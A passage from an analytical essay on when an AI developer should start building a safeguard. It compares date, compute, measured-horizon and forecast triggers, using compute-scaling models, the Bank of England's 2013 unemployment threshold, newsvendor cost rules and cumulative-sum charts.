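In the invented example, λ/β is 1, because research compute and efficiency both double twice a year. If growth in research compute halves today, to 1 doubling a year, efficiency growth halves too. The horizon then doubles once a year instead of twice, which moves the crossing from month 24 to month 48 and puts the latest safe start in month 39, as in the earlier case of weak demand.

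The earlier scarce-chip case assumed that algorithmic efficiency would stay on its old path, and its forecast date was 16 months sooner. If better algorithms require more experimental compute, as this model assumes, it hardly matters whether scarce chips or weak demand caused the slowdown, as long as it affects both training and experiments.

The month 48 forecast uses the long-run relationship, but efficiency takes time to settle into it. Whitfill and colleagues consider the delay minor because compute is growing so fast that the adjustment is half complete within months, though they note that it takes longer in a slowdown. The size of the effect depends on β and λ separately. If both are 1, efficiency gains about 1.6 doublings in the first year after the slowdown, 1.2 in the second and 1.1 in the third. The horizon then reaches 160 hours around month 42, about six months earlier. That difference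 is small for a forecast of the 2030s, but it is two thirds of this developer's lead time, and a developer that waited until month 39 to start its safeguard would finish late.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of training compute among language models that share the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

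They fitted one slope to all combinations of model family and benchmark but allowed each combination its own level. The slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3 on the same amount of text, leaving the largest model with relatively little for its size. Replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same accuracy at predicting text raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was the 0.454 already mentioned.

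A fit that close is encouraging, but several of the 30 points come from the same model tested on different benchmarks, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent points would. Both families are also well behind the models that a trigger has to be set for in advance.

The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. The horizon has grown faster than a slope of 0.454 would predict from the growth in training compute, and the remainder implies that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. This figure is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

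The test holds algorithms fixed, so it doesn't check the model's second step, in which experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. That claim rests on theory and on the steady trends. But the trends would look the same if efficiency had improved at a constant rate regardless of compute, because the horizon would still have grown at ε times the sum of two constant rates. The two explanations give different forecasts only when compute growth changes, and in the example the difference is 16 months.

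Other fields offer some indirect support for a link between hardware and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* points out that better algorithms and better hardware have contributed about equally to progress in chess engines and in two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. This would make sense if researchers needed faster machines to test new algorithms, or if some algorithms worked well only on faster machines. If algorithms advanced through insight alone, the similar contributions would be an odd coincidence. Epoch AI calls the conclusion speculative.

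### Why harder milestones slip further

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converting dollars to FLOP with some guesswork about chips, prices and utilisation. They then took the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth and multiplied it by the compute growth that OpenAI expected:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

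OpenAI's projections, as reported in the press, ran to 2030. They stayed close to the historical trend until about 2028, then showed slower growth. After 2030, the paper assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate.

This path delays the one-month horizon by four years at 50% success, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80% success. It delays the one-week horizon at 50% success by only two years. The paper describes the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the pattern of longer delays for longer tasks and higher success rates is more informative than the dates.

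The pattern arises because a slowdown affects only the growth that follows it. Suppose the invented developer's compute stays on its path for a year and then grows half as fast. Suppose also that its models' 80% horizon is a quarter of their 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours today.

| Milestone | Doublings needed from today | On the assumed path | With growth halved from month 12 | Delay |
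|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success | 2 | month 12 | month 12 | none |
| 160 hours at 50% success | 4 | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |
| 160 hours at 80% success | 6 | month 36 | month 60 | 24 months |

These dates ignore the settling time. Once growth halves, each remaining month of progress takes two months, so the delay equals the time that was left until the original date when the slowdown began. A developer with several thresholds should therefore not move all its triggers by the same number of months when compute slows, and the trigger for a capability that is nearly here may not need to move at all.

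Diminishing returns make the delays longer. Whitfill and colleagues refitted the Llama and Qwen data with a response coefficient that could change with compute, and the coefficient fell as compute grew. The fit improved to an R² of 0.972, though an extra parameter usually improves a fit. With a falling coefficient, a given horizon needs more compute, and more of that compute has to come from the slow years. The delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

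To see why, suppose that the invented developer's coefficient drops from 0.5 to 0.25 once its models pass 80 hours. The last doubling, from 80 to 160 hours, then takes 4 doublings of effective compute instead of 2. The models reach 160 hours in month 30 if compute stays on its path, or in month 60 if compute growth is halved from today. The slowdown therefore delays the date by 30 months, compared with 24 when the coefficient was constant.

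The paper concludes that its main results are a lower bound on the delay if returns do diminish. Whether they do is still unresolved. With steady compute growth, a falling coefficient should have slowed the growth of the horizon, unless something else offset it. Kwa and colleagues saw no slowing by early 2025, and if anything the trend had sped up.

### Staff and the division of compute

In the main version of the model, researchers matter only through the compute they use. An appendix adds human staff, whose number at OpenAI has grown 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves while hiring continues, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%, and the invented developer's date is about month 44 instead of month 48. If hiring also slowed in proportion, which is plausible because compute and hiring both depend on investment, the figures would return to 50% and month 48.

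The assumption of fixed shares is riskier. Whitfill and colleagues show that dropping it adds a correction to the growth of effective compute:

(*s*ᴱ − (λ/β) × *s*ᶜ) × ( *g*(*C*) − *g*(*E*) ),

where *s*ᴱ and *s*ᶜ are the shares of research compute that go to experiments and training. The correction disappears if training and experiments grow equally fast, or if their shares are in proportion to their returns. The authors find both conditions plausible. But elsewhere they assume that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. With a λ/β of 0.95, the first bracket is then 0.9 − 0.095, or about 0.8, which is far from zero. The approximation therefore depends on training and experiments growing at similar rates.

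Suppose also that the invented developer initially spends a tenth of its research compute on training. Its total research compute still doubles twice a year, but it favours experiments, so training compute doubles only once a year. Experimental compute then grows by about 2.1 doublings a year. Effective compute gains about 3.1 doublings a year instead of 4, so the models reach 160 hours around month 31, seven months later than before, even though total research compute has stayed on its assumed path.

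### When AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues can rule out a software-only singularity because compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress in their main model. In other models, AI systems speed up this progress by doing researchers' work. Tom Davidson's takeoff model divides AI research into many tasks, which AI systems take over as effective compute grows. The AI Futures model separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments. It also treats compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck, so faster coding helps less and less once researchers are waiting for chips.

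The feedback loop in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) runs through the whole economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software, which together determine effective compute. Effective compute determines how many of the economy's tasks AI can do and how cheaply. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest at each point to maximize the value of consumption over time.

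A small extension of the invented example shows the effect of feedback. Let *c* be the yearly doublings of research compute and *a* the yearly doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Without feedback, *a* = *c*. Now suppose that each doubling of effective compute also improves the AI researchers enough to add a further *f* doublings of efficiency:

*a* = *c* + *f* × (*c* + *a*), which gives *a* = *c* × (1 + *f*) / (1 − *f*).

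With *f* = 1/3 and *c* = 2, efficiency doubles 4 times a year instead of twice. Effective compute then doubles 6 times a year and the horizon 3 times, so the models reach 160 hours in month 16. Work on the safeguard must now start by month 7, so a developer that followed the original forecast and started in month 15 would finish 8 months too late. As *f* approaches 1, the growth rate of efficiency rises without limit, and when *f* is 1 or more, there is no steady rate, a case known as the software-only singularity.

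When *f* is below 1, horizon growth is still proportional to compute growth, so halving *c* moves the date from month 16 to month 32. But the past ratio is no longer reliable, because it comes mostly from years when AI systems contributed little to research. The ratio rises as their contribution grows, so a forecast that uses the past ratio will give a date that is too late.

Feedback also means that a forecaster can't assume a path for algorithmic efficiency separately from compute. Suppose she models a chip shortage by lowering *c* from 2 to 1 and leaving *a* at 4. The equation gives 1 + (1/3) × (1 + 4), or about 2.7 doublings of efficiency, not 4. To keep 4, she would have to assume that something outside the model, such as a run of lucky discoveries, supplies the missing 1.3 doublings every year. In this extended example, she can still assume a path for compute and let the model calculate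 efficiency. In *GATE*, she can't assume a compute path without overriding the planner, because the model also determines investment in compute. She would have to make assumptions about earlier causes instead, such as the cost of expanding chip production or the difficulty of automating the remaining tasks.

These models replace a simple and perhaps wrong assumption with many uncertain ones. *GATE* still treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity, which, according to its documentation, misses differences in how much an improvement helps at different scales. Estimating *f* is also difficult because nobody has long experience of AI systems doing AI research.

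The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its tentative estimate was about 80%, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

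Taken at face value, this contradicts a model in which progress speeds up only when compute does, though not completely, because the model's input includes experimental compute, which could have grown faster even if training compute did not. The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the claim that AI caused the acceleration.

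Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were roughly right, most of that gain did not turn into faster progress, which would make sense if experiments still had to wait for compute. But people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

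Research automation at OpenAI is uneven. Its agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says that people remain central to its research. This suggests that the feedback is already present but partial, and a developer can allow for it by forecasting with more than one value of *f*. The invented developer would get month 24 with no feedback and month 16 with *f* at 1/3. If its horizon growth doubled without extra compute, roughly as METR's central estimate suggests for Anthropic's index, the date would be month 12, and work on the safeguard would have to start in month 3.

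## Setting the trigger: a date, an input level, a measured capability or a forecast

The invented developer expects a 160-hour horizon in month 24, leaving aside feedback from AI systems that do research. Its safeguard takes 9 months, so work has to begin by month 15. The developer could write that date into its plan, or it could tie the start to the growth of its effective compute, the horizon its models reach in tests, or its latest forecast. If everything goes to plan, all four triggers start the work on the same day. They differ in how early and how reliably people can read them, and in how late the work starts when part of the forecast is wrong.

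### Four ways to write month 15

The date trigger is simply the latest safe start, month 15.

For a trigger on compute, the developer works back from the effective compute that a 160-hour horizon requires, which is 256 times today's level. Effective compute doubles every 3 months, so it will double three times while the team builds the safeguard. Work has to start when effective compute has grown by a factor of

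256 / 2^(9/3) = 32.

The horizon doubles every 6 months, so by the same reasoning the work has to start when tests show a horizon of

160 / 2^(9/6) ≈ 57 hours.

The last option is a forecast that the developer keeps updating. If inputs stay on plan, the forecast crossing is 18 months away in month 6 and 12 months away in month 12. The team starts when it is 9 months away, which would be month 15.

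The compute and horizon triggers are set below the danger level by the growth expected during the lead time. If the safeguard took 12 months to build, work would have to start at 16-fold compute growth or a 40-hour horizon. The 57-hour and 32-fold levels both depend on a forecast of growth in the nine months before the danger level is reached. The 32-fold level also depends on the response coefficient, which was used to derive the figure of 256.

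### Reading and checking them

The Bank of England faced a similar choice in August 2013, when it wanted to tell the public how long it would keep its interest rate at 0.5%. Its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains why it decided against a date. A date is easy to understand, but almost any change in the economy would change the right date, and a date doesn't show which changes matter or by how much. Moving the date could also look like breaking a promise, as Goodhart had warned about published interest-rate paths.

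The Bank preferred to tie its promise to the state of the economy. It considered whether each possible measure was central to how monetary policy works, how likely the measure was to mislead, how good the data were, and how easily the public would understand it. It chose the unemployment rate. Data on the cash value of national output were a weakness, because the first estimate appears two months after the quarter ends and statisticians often revise it heavily. The output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce, was too uncertain.

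A date is the easiest of the developer's triggers to check. Everyone can see whether month 15 has arrived, so the developer can't get more time without openly moving the date. The safeguard team also knows long in advance when to hire.

A developer can also tell early when it will reach the compute trigger, because it plans its training runs months before it has a model to test. The trigger is harder to check, because records show the training compute but algorithmic efficiency is an estimate, and a developer that wants to delay the work can pick a low one. If efficiency really doubles twice a year and the developer puts it at 1.5 doublings, its measured effective compute grows by 3.5 doublings a year instead of 4. It then reaches the 32-fold trigger in month 17, and the developer starts the work two months late. A trigger on training compute alone would avoid this dispute, but it would miss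 any change in algorithmic progress.

The measured horizon is the trigger closest to the capability that worries the developer, but it is available only after someone has tested a finished model. If the developer tests every four months, a model could pass 57 hours just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. To be safe, the developer should start the work at the first result above 36 hours, because a horizon just under 36 hours will grow to just under 57 in four months. The developer can also influence the result by choosing certain tasks or making little effort to get the model's best performance. Even honest tests are noisy, so if one result above the threshold is enough to start the work, frequent testing makes a false start more likely, since each test is another chance of an overestimate. Requiring two such results in a row reduces that risk but delays the start by the time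 between tests.

A forecast can draw on everything the developer knows, including its compute plans and test results, but it is the easiest of the four triggers to manipulate. Someone who would rather wait can adjust assumptions until the date moves. The Bank of England faced a related problem when it said its promise would lapse if its own inflation forecast rose too high. It acknowledged that this gave only partial protection, because the forecast relied on the same uncertain estimate of spare capacity as the rest of its policy. It therefore added a separate condition based on the inflation that households, companies and financial markets expected. A developer could similarly ask an outside forecaster for a second date and start on the earlier of the two.

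### When the forecast is wrong

If effective compute stays on its path but the true response coefficient is two thirds instead of 0.5, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months and reaches 160 hours in month 18. The latest safe start is then month 9.

| Trigger | Start on plan | Start with a coefficient of two thirds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 15 | month 15 | month 15 | 6 months late |
| Effective compute up 32-fold | month 15 | month 15 | 6 months late |
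| Horizon of 57 hours | month 15 | about month 11 | about 2 months late |
| Forecast crossing 9 months away, growth rate revised | month 15 | month 9 | on time |

The horizon trigger does better than the date trigger because the horizon has grown faster than expected. It is still late because the 57-hour threshold was set by assuming that the last one and a half doublings would take nine months, and they now take less than seven months.

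The forecast trigger is on time only if the forecaster has noticed the faster growth by month 9. If she starts from the latest measured horizon but still assumes a doubling every six months, her forecast will put the crossing nine months away exactly when the horizon reaches 57 hours, so her trigger will fire at the same time as the horizon trigger.

In the earlier example of measurement error, today's true horizon is 14 hours, the tests show 10, and the latest safe start is month 12. If the tests keep underestimating by the same factor, all four triggers start the work in month 15, three months late. If the developer corrects its tests before month 12, the horizon and forecast triggers move to the right month automatically, but someone has to remember to update the date and the compute level. The triggers also give different start months when effective compute departs from its assumed path,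 because a fixed date doesn't respond to compute.

### Starting early because delay costs more

The developer doesn't know the latest safe start date exactly, so if it aims for its central estimate, it will be late about half the time. That is reasonable only if starting a month late is as bad as starting a month early, and for a safeguard, starting late is probably worse.

Let *S* be the true latest month in which the developer can safely start work on the safeguard, and let *s* be the month in which it does start. Each month of starting too early adds a loss of *a*, because engineers work on the safeguard before it is needed. Each month of starting too late adds a loss of *b*, because models with the dangerous capability go without the safeguard. Let F(*s*) be the probability that *S* has already passed by month *s*.

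Consider whether to wait one moment longer. With probability 1 − F(*s*) the latest safe start is still ahead, and waiting saves money at the rate *a*. With probability F(*s*) it has passed, and waiting adds to the damage at the rate *b*. The developer should wait as long as the expected saving is larger, and start when the two are equal:

*a* × (1 − F(*s*)) = *b* × F(*s*), which gives F(*s*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

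If delay costs nine times as much per month as an early start, the right-hand side is 1/10. The developer should therefore start at the 10% point of the distribution of *S*, the month by which there is a one in ten chance that it is already too late. If *S* follows a normal distribution with a mean of month 15 and a standard deviation of 4 months, that point is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean:

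15 − 1.28 × 4 ≈ month 10.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to stock when unsold copies and missed sales cost different amounts.

If the developer started in month 15, it would be early by an average of 1.6 months and late by an average of 1.6 months, where the first average counts every case in which it isn't early as zero, and the second does the same for cases in which it isn't late. The expected loss would be 16*a*. If it started in month 10, it would be early by an average of 5.2 months and late by an average of 0.2 months, and the expected loss would fall to 7*a*.

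The cost ratio is usually a guess, but the start date doesn't depend on it very strongly. A ratio of 4 would put the start in about month 12, and a ratio of 19 in about month 8. If the standard deviation were 2 months instead of 4, the developer could wait until the middle of month 12, and the expected cost would be half as large.

On the assumed path, a start in month 10 corresponds to tenfold growth in effective compute, a horizon of 32 hours, or a forecast that puts the crossing 14 months away. But the standard deviation of 4 months reflects the developer's uncertainty today, and some of that will be resolved by the time its models near 57 hours. If the standard deviation has fallen to 2 months by then, the horizon trigger needs a margin of only about two and a half months, which puts it at 42 hours instead of 32. A trigger based on measurements therefore lets the developer wait longer,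 on average, for the same risk.

The developer can use the rule itself as the forecast trigger. The latest safe start has passed if the models will reach 160 hours within the next nine months, so the developer starts when the chance of that reaches 10%. Similarly, the Bank's promise would lapse if the committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5%, half a point above target, 18 to 24 months later. By the cost-ratio rule, a 50% cut-off suits someone for whom acting too early and acting too late are equally bad.

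The rule assumes that the harm from delay is proportional to its length. If being late at all did serious damage, the developer should start sooner. For example, a fixed loss equivalent to 20 months of early work would move the start from month 10 to about month 8. The rule also requires the distribution of *S* to include uncertainty about the lead time, because projects like the safeguard may well overrun.

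The normal curve is only a convenient approximation. Uncertainty about growth tends to spread late dates out more than early ones. If the horizon gains 2.5 doublings a year instead of 2, the crossing comes 5 months earlier, while at 1.5 doublings it comes 8 months later. This alone would make the normal curve's 10% point somewhat too early. The possibility that AI systems speed up research has the opposite effect. With the feedback parameter *f* at 1/3, the latest safe start was month 7. If the developer gives that case a 20% chance, the 10% point lies near month 7, which an average over all cases would not show.

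The rule also treats the start as a single decision. In practice the developer can reconsider every month, and waiting may be worth a little extra risk if a test next month could settle whether to start. The developer can also split the work, doing the cheap design stage early and the expensive engineering later.

### Acting on a forecast that assumes no action

The cost-ratio rule also assumes that starting the work does not change when the dangerous capability arrives. This holds if the work is building a safeguard, but not if it is slowing AI development.

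Suppose the developer's policy is to halve the growth rate of its research compute once its models are forecast to reach a 160-hour time horizon in 9 months. It does so in month 15. If we ignore the settling time in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon's growth rate halves too, so the remaining progress takes 18 months instead of 9. The models are at 95 hours in month 24, when the original forecast had them at 160, and they reach 160 hours in month 33.

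The forecast of 160 hours assumed that compute would keep growing at the old rate, but the developer slowed down because of the forecast. To score it fairly, the forecaster has to rerun it on the path that compute actually followed, with growth halved from month 15. The rerun gives 95 hours, which matches the actual result, so the model was right. A developer that instead compared 160 with 95 would conclude that the forecast had been far too high. It would trust its forecasts less each time a trigger worked, and might ignore the next one.

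Including the expected response in the forecast doesn't solve the problem. In month 15 the forecaster, knowing the policy, would predict the crossing for month 33, which is 18 months away. The trigger requires a predicted crossing within 9 months, so the developer wouldn't slow down, and the models would reach 160 hours in month 24. Neither forecast is consistent with the action it leads to. The economists Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford analysed this kind of circularity in 1997. If a central bank set policy using private forecasts of inflation, and succeeded perfectly, the forecasts would always show inflation on target, so the bank couldn't use them to decide how to adjust its policy.

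The remedy is to base the trigger on a forecast that explicitly assumes no action, and to publish a second forecast that includes the action. The Bank of England came close to this in November 2013. Its *Inflation Report November 2013* (2013) based the main forecast on the market path for interest rates, but also described what would happen if the rate stayed at 0.5% even after unemployment had fallen to the level named in the Bank's promise. Inflation would end up only a little above target. According to the *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting 6 and 7 November 2013* (2013), national output would be just under 1 percentage point higher than on the market path. A no-action forecast that runs past the trigger shows what the action would prevent. Here a rate rise would have prevented very little, which was an early sign that the Bank might not raise its rate once the trigger was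 reached.

A safeguard can also make a forecast of harm false. If a developer predicts misuse without a safeguard, builds one, and sees no misuse, it can't tell from the outcome alone whether the safeguard worked or the danger was never there. The developer can account for a change in compute by putting the observed amount into the model, but it can't do the same here because nobody observed what would have happened without the safeguard.

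### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England promised not to raise its interest rate at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. It chose that level by a version of the lead-time argument. Its staff thought unemployment could settle at about 6.5% in the medium term. Interest rates take time to affect the economy, so the Bank expected to have to begin withdrawing its support before unemployment got that low, and it needed a level between 7.8% and 6.5% at which to reconsider.

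The Bank called its 7% a "threshold", at which it would only reassess whether to raise the rate. It reserved the word "trigger" for a condition that would lead to an immediate rise, whatever the circumstances. It argued that no single measure describes the economy well enough to justify an automatic response. The conditions that would cancel the promise were called "knockouts", and there was one on forecast inflation, one on expected inflation and one on risks to the financial system.

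Committee member Broadbent (2013), in *Conditional guidance as a response to supply uncertainty*, defended using unemployment as the trigger because productivity was so hard to predict. If workers produced more per hour, companies could meet rising demand without hiring, so unemployment would fall slowly and the interest rate would stay low for longer. The Bank therefore did not have to know in advance how productivity would develop.

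The Bank of England still had to forecast when unemployment would reach 7%, and its forecast was badly wrong. Its *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) assumed the interest rate would stay at 0.5% and judged that unemployment was as likely to reach 7% after the forecast period ended in the third quarter of 2016 as before. It expected unemployment to stay above 7.5% for the rest of 2013. The forecast also assumed that the promise itself would help the economy a little by making the existing stimulus more effective.

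| Bank report | Latest unemployment rate | When the Bank expected 7% | Assumed interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 7.8% (March–May) | even odds by the third quarter of 2016 | constant at 0.5% |
| November 2013 | 7.7% (June–August) | two in five by the end of 2014, three in five by the end of 2015 | market path |
| February 2014 | 7.1% (September–November) | by spring 2014 | market path |
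| May 2014 | 6.9% (December–February) | already passed | market path |

The August and November forecasts are hard to compare because the interest-rate path changed. The Herald reported that the Bank's new date for 7% unemployment was around the third quarter of 2015 on the market path, but around the end of 2014 if the rate stayed at 0.5%. Only the second date is comparable with August's, and it is more than a year and a half earlier. Outside forecasters did no better. In November, the economist Costas Milas thought unemployment might not return to 7% until the second quarter of 2016. In December, *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, predicted that it would do so in the second quarter of 2015.

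Unemployment fell below 7% about two and a half years before the date by which the Bank had given even odds of this happening in its August forecast. The interest rate cannot explain the error, because it stayed at 0.5% until August 2016, as the forecast had assumed, according to Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2017). The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) noted that almost half a million more people had found work since August, while productivity had barely picked up. The August report had warned that unemployment would fall faster if productivity stayed weak, so the Bank had described the mechanism correctly but misjudged how much productivity would grow.

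The threshold also turned out to be a poor guide to when the rate should rise. By February, inflation had fallen to the 2% target sooner than expected, and the Bank saw room for the economy to grow further. It had also lowered its estimate of medium-term unemployment from about 6.5% to between 6% and 6.5%, so 7% seemed further from the point at which support should end. Central Banking's *Vaguer guidance in vogue as unemployment continues to confound* reported that, on the day in January when statisticians published the 7.1% figure, the committee's minutes already showed that it saw no immediate need to raise the rate even if unemployment soon reached 7%.

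Even unemployment, a well-established measure, wavered near the threshold. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) records that unemployment rose back to 7.2% in the last quarter of 2013, after months of decline, before dropping to 6.9%. If crossing the threshold had automatically triggered a rise in interest rates, the Bank would have had to raise its rate that spring, when inflation was down to 1.6%. It did not do so until November 2017, when the rate went from 0.25% back to 0.5% (Bank of England, 2017). A promise not to raise the rate before autumn 2016 would have been a better guide for the public than the 7% threshold, though by luck.

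Reassessing instead of acting automatically served the Bank well, since it can raise its rate at its next meeting. But a developer with a safeguard to build has a nine-month lead time, and any month spent reassessing comes out of it. If delay is the worse mistake, the developer should start the work automatically and use the reassessment to decide whether to stop it.

In February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader statement. It estimated that the economy had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of national output, and saw room to use up some of it before raising the rate. Increases would then be gradual, at a pace meant to eliminate the spare capacity over the next two to three years while keeping inflation close to target. Even after that, the Bank expected the rate to stay well below its pre-crisis average of 5%. The economist George Buckley, in *Carney's forward guidance replaced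 by traditional policymaking*, saw this as a return to the traditional approach of judging all the economic news as it came in. The new guidance took account of more evidence than the unemployment rate alone, but it was much harder to check than whether unemployment had reached 7%, because nobody can observe spare capacity directly. By May the committee's members disagreed about how much was left.

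## Moving the trigger when the input leaves its path

Six months into its plan, the invented developer finds that its effective compute has grown eightfold instead of the expected fourfold, or 3 doublings instead of 2. The 160-hour horizon will probably arrive before month 24, so the safeguard team may have to start before month 15. How much earlier depends on whether the extra doubling was a one-time jump or the start of faster growth.

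### One jump or faster growth

In a level shift, the input jumps once and then grows at the old rate. This could happen because a data centre opened ahead of schedule, or because researchers found a trick that halves the cost of training but can't be repeated. In a growth shift, the growth rate changes. Investors may have agreed to pay for faster expansion over several years, or AI systems may have begun to speed up the developer's research.

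The 160-hour horizon needs 8 doublings of effective compute, and 5 remain. After a level shift, growth is still 4 doublings a year, so the remaining 5 take 15 months. The models then reach 160 hours in month 21, and work on the safeguard has to start by month 12. If growth has shifted to 6 doublings a year, the remaining 5 take 10 months. The models then reach 160 hours in month 16, and work on the safeguard has to start by month 7, a month after the measurement.

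| | As planned | Level shift | Growth shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute in month 6 (today = 1) | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Doublings a year after month 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 160-hour horizon | month 24 | month 21 | month 16 |
| Latest safe start | month 15 | month 12 | month 7 |
| Date trigger (month 15) | on time | 3 months late | 8 months late |
| 32-fold compute trigger | month 15, on time | month 12, on time | month 10, 3 months late |

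The date trigger fails in both cases, while the compute trigger copes with the jump but not with faster growth.

A jump can also reverse. If it happened only because the developer received next year's chips early, growth will be slow for a while and effective compute will return to its old path. The right time to start is still month 15, so a developer that reacted to the jump would start too soon.

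### The trigger-level formula

To see why the compute trigger handles the two shifts differently, count effective compute in doublings above today's level. Let *K* be the critical level, *T* the lead time in years, and *r* the number of doublings a year during the lead time. Work has to start *T* years before the input reaches *K*. In that time the input will grow by *r* × *T* doublings, so

trigger level = *K* − *r* × *T*.

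On the original path this is 8 − 4 × 0.75 = 5 doublings, or 32-fold growth. At 6 doublings a year it is 8 − 6 × 0.75 = 3.5 doublings, or about 11-fold growth. The developer reaches 3 doublings in month 6 and 3.5 in month 7, so it must start in month 7.

Neither the date nor the current level of the input appears in the formula. A level shift therefore leaves the trigger level unchanged, and the input simply gets there sooner, by exactly the right amount. A growth shift changes *r*, so the old trigger level is wrong. Suppose the developer set its trigger for a growth rate of *r*₀ but the input now grows at *r*₁. When it reaches the trigger, *r*₀ × *T* doublings remain, and these take *r*₀ × *T* / *r*₁ years. The start is late by

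*T* × (1 − *r*₀ / *r*₁).

In the example, this is 9 × (1 − 4/6) = 3 months. With an 18-month lead time, the same change in growth would make the start 6 months late, so projects with long lead times need the closest monitoring of growth. If growth slowed to 3 doublings a year, the formula would give −3, so the developer would start 3 months early.

The same calculation applies to a trigger on the measured horizon. If effective compute doubles six times a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, and the trigger should fall from 57 hours to about 34 hours.

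The rate *r* describes the next nine months, so the developer has to forecast it even with perfect measurements of the input so far. Growth over the past six months is evidence about *r*, and so are chip orders and budgets. Input drift is usually no reason to change *K*, because *K* depends on the response coefficient. But if the drift comes from a different use of compute, the coefficient may not apply, and *K* may need to change.

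A forecast that extends growth from the measured horizon can leave out a level shift in compute. Whitfill and colleagues note that their forecast depends only on the slope of the compute path, so a gap in level between their two paths doesn't affect it. They also note that new compute takes time to produce better algorithms and finished models. If the invented developer's compute has just jumped, its latest model may come from before the jump. A forecaster who starts from that model's horizon and assumes the usual growth will miss the extra doubling until a newer model appears.

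### Waiting for proof

A cautious manager might want proof that growth has changed before moving the trigger. Factories have a similar problem with machines that slip slightly out of adjustment. The simplest control charts test each measurement separately, which works well for a large, sudden fault. Bourazas explains in lecture slides on statistical process control that this ignores recent history, and that accumulating evidence reveals a small but lasting shift much faster. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of departures from the expected value and gives an alarm when the total becomes too large.

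The developer can draw one for its quarterly growth. It expects 1 doubling a quarter, and suppose that growth normally varies around this with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each quarter it updates the total *S*:

new *S* = max( 0, old *S* + (observed growth − 1) / 0.3 − 0.5 ).

The 0.5 is an allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the total never falls below zero. The developer sets the alarm at 4 standard deviations. If growth has shifted to 6 doublings a year, or 1.5 a quarter, each quarter adds about 1.17 to the total (0.5 / 0.3 − 0.5).

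| Month | Total after a growth shift | Total after a one-doubling jump in the first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 4.7 (alarm) | 1.3 |

The alarm comes in month 12, five months after work on the safeguard should have started. The old 32-fold trigger is also late, but it would have started the work in month 10. In month 6, when the developer most needs help, the two columns show the same total, so the developer can't use the chart to distinguish a growth shift from a jump. If the jump had come in the second quarter instead of the first, its total would have been higher than the growth shift's.

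The developer could set the alarm lower. With independent, normally distributed fluctuations and no drift, an alarm set at 4 goes off falsely about once in 340 readings, or more than 80 years of quarterly data. That may suit a factory that takes hundreds of readings a week, but it is far too strict for a developer that expects to reach the critical level in two years. An alarm set at 2 would go off falsely about once in ten years, and would have gone off in month 6. It would also have gone off in month 3 after a harmless jump, so it is only a reason to look into the cause.

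These error rates assume that the developer knows the expected growth and its standard deviation exactly. Estimating them from a short record can change a chart's false-alarm rate drastically, and a developer with two years of quarterly data has eight readings. (A chart of the input also can't show whether the forecasts of capability lean to one side, which is a matter for rolling tests of forecast bias.)

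### Acting on two readings at once

Since proof comes too late, the developer has to decide in month 6, while both explanations are still plausible. The earlier cost-ratio rule still works. Let *p* be the probability of a growth shift, *a* the cost of a month of early work, and 9*a* the cost of a month of delay.

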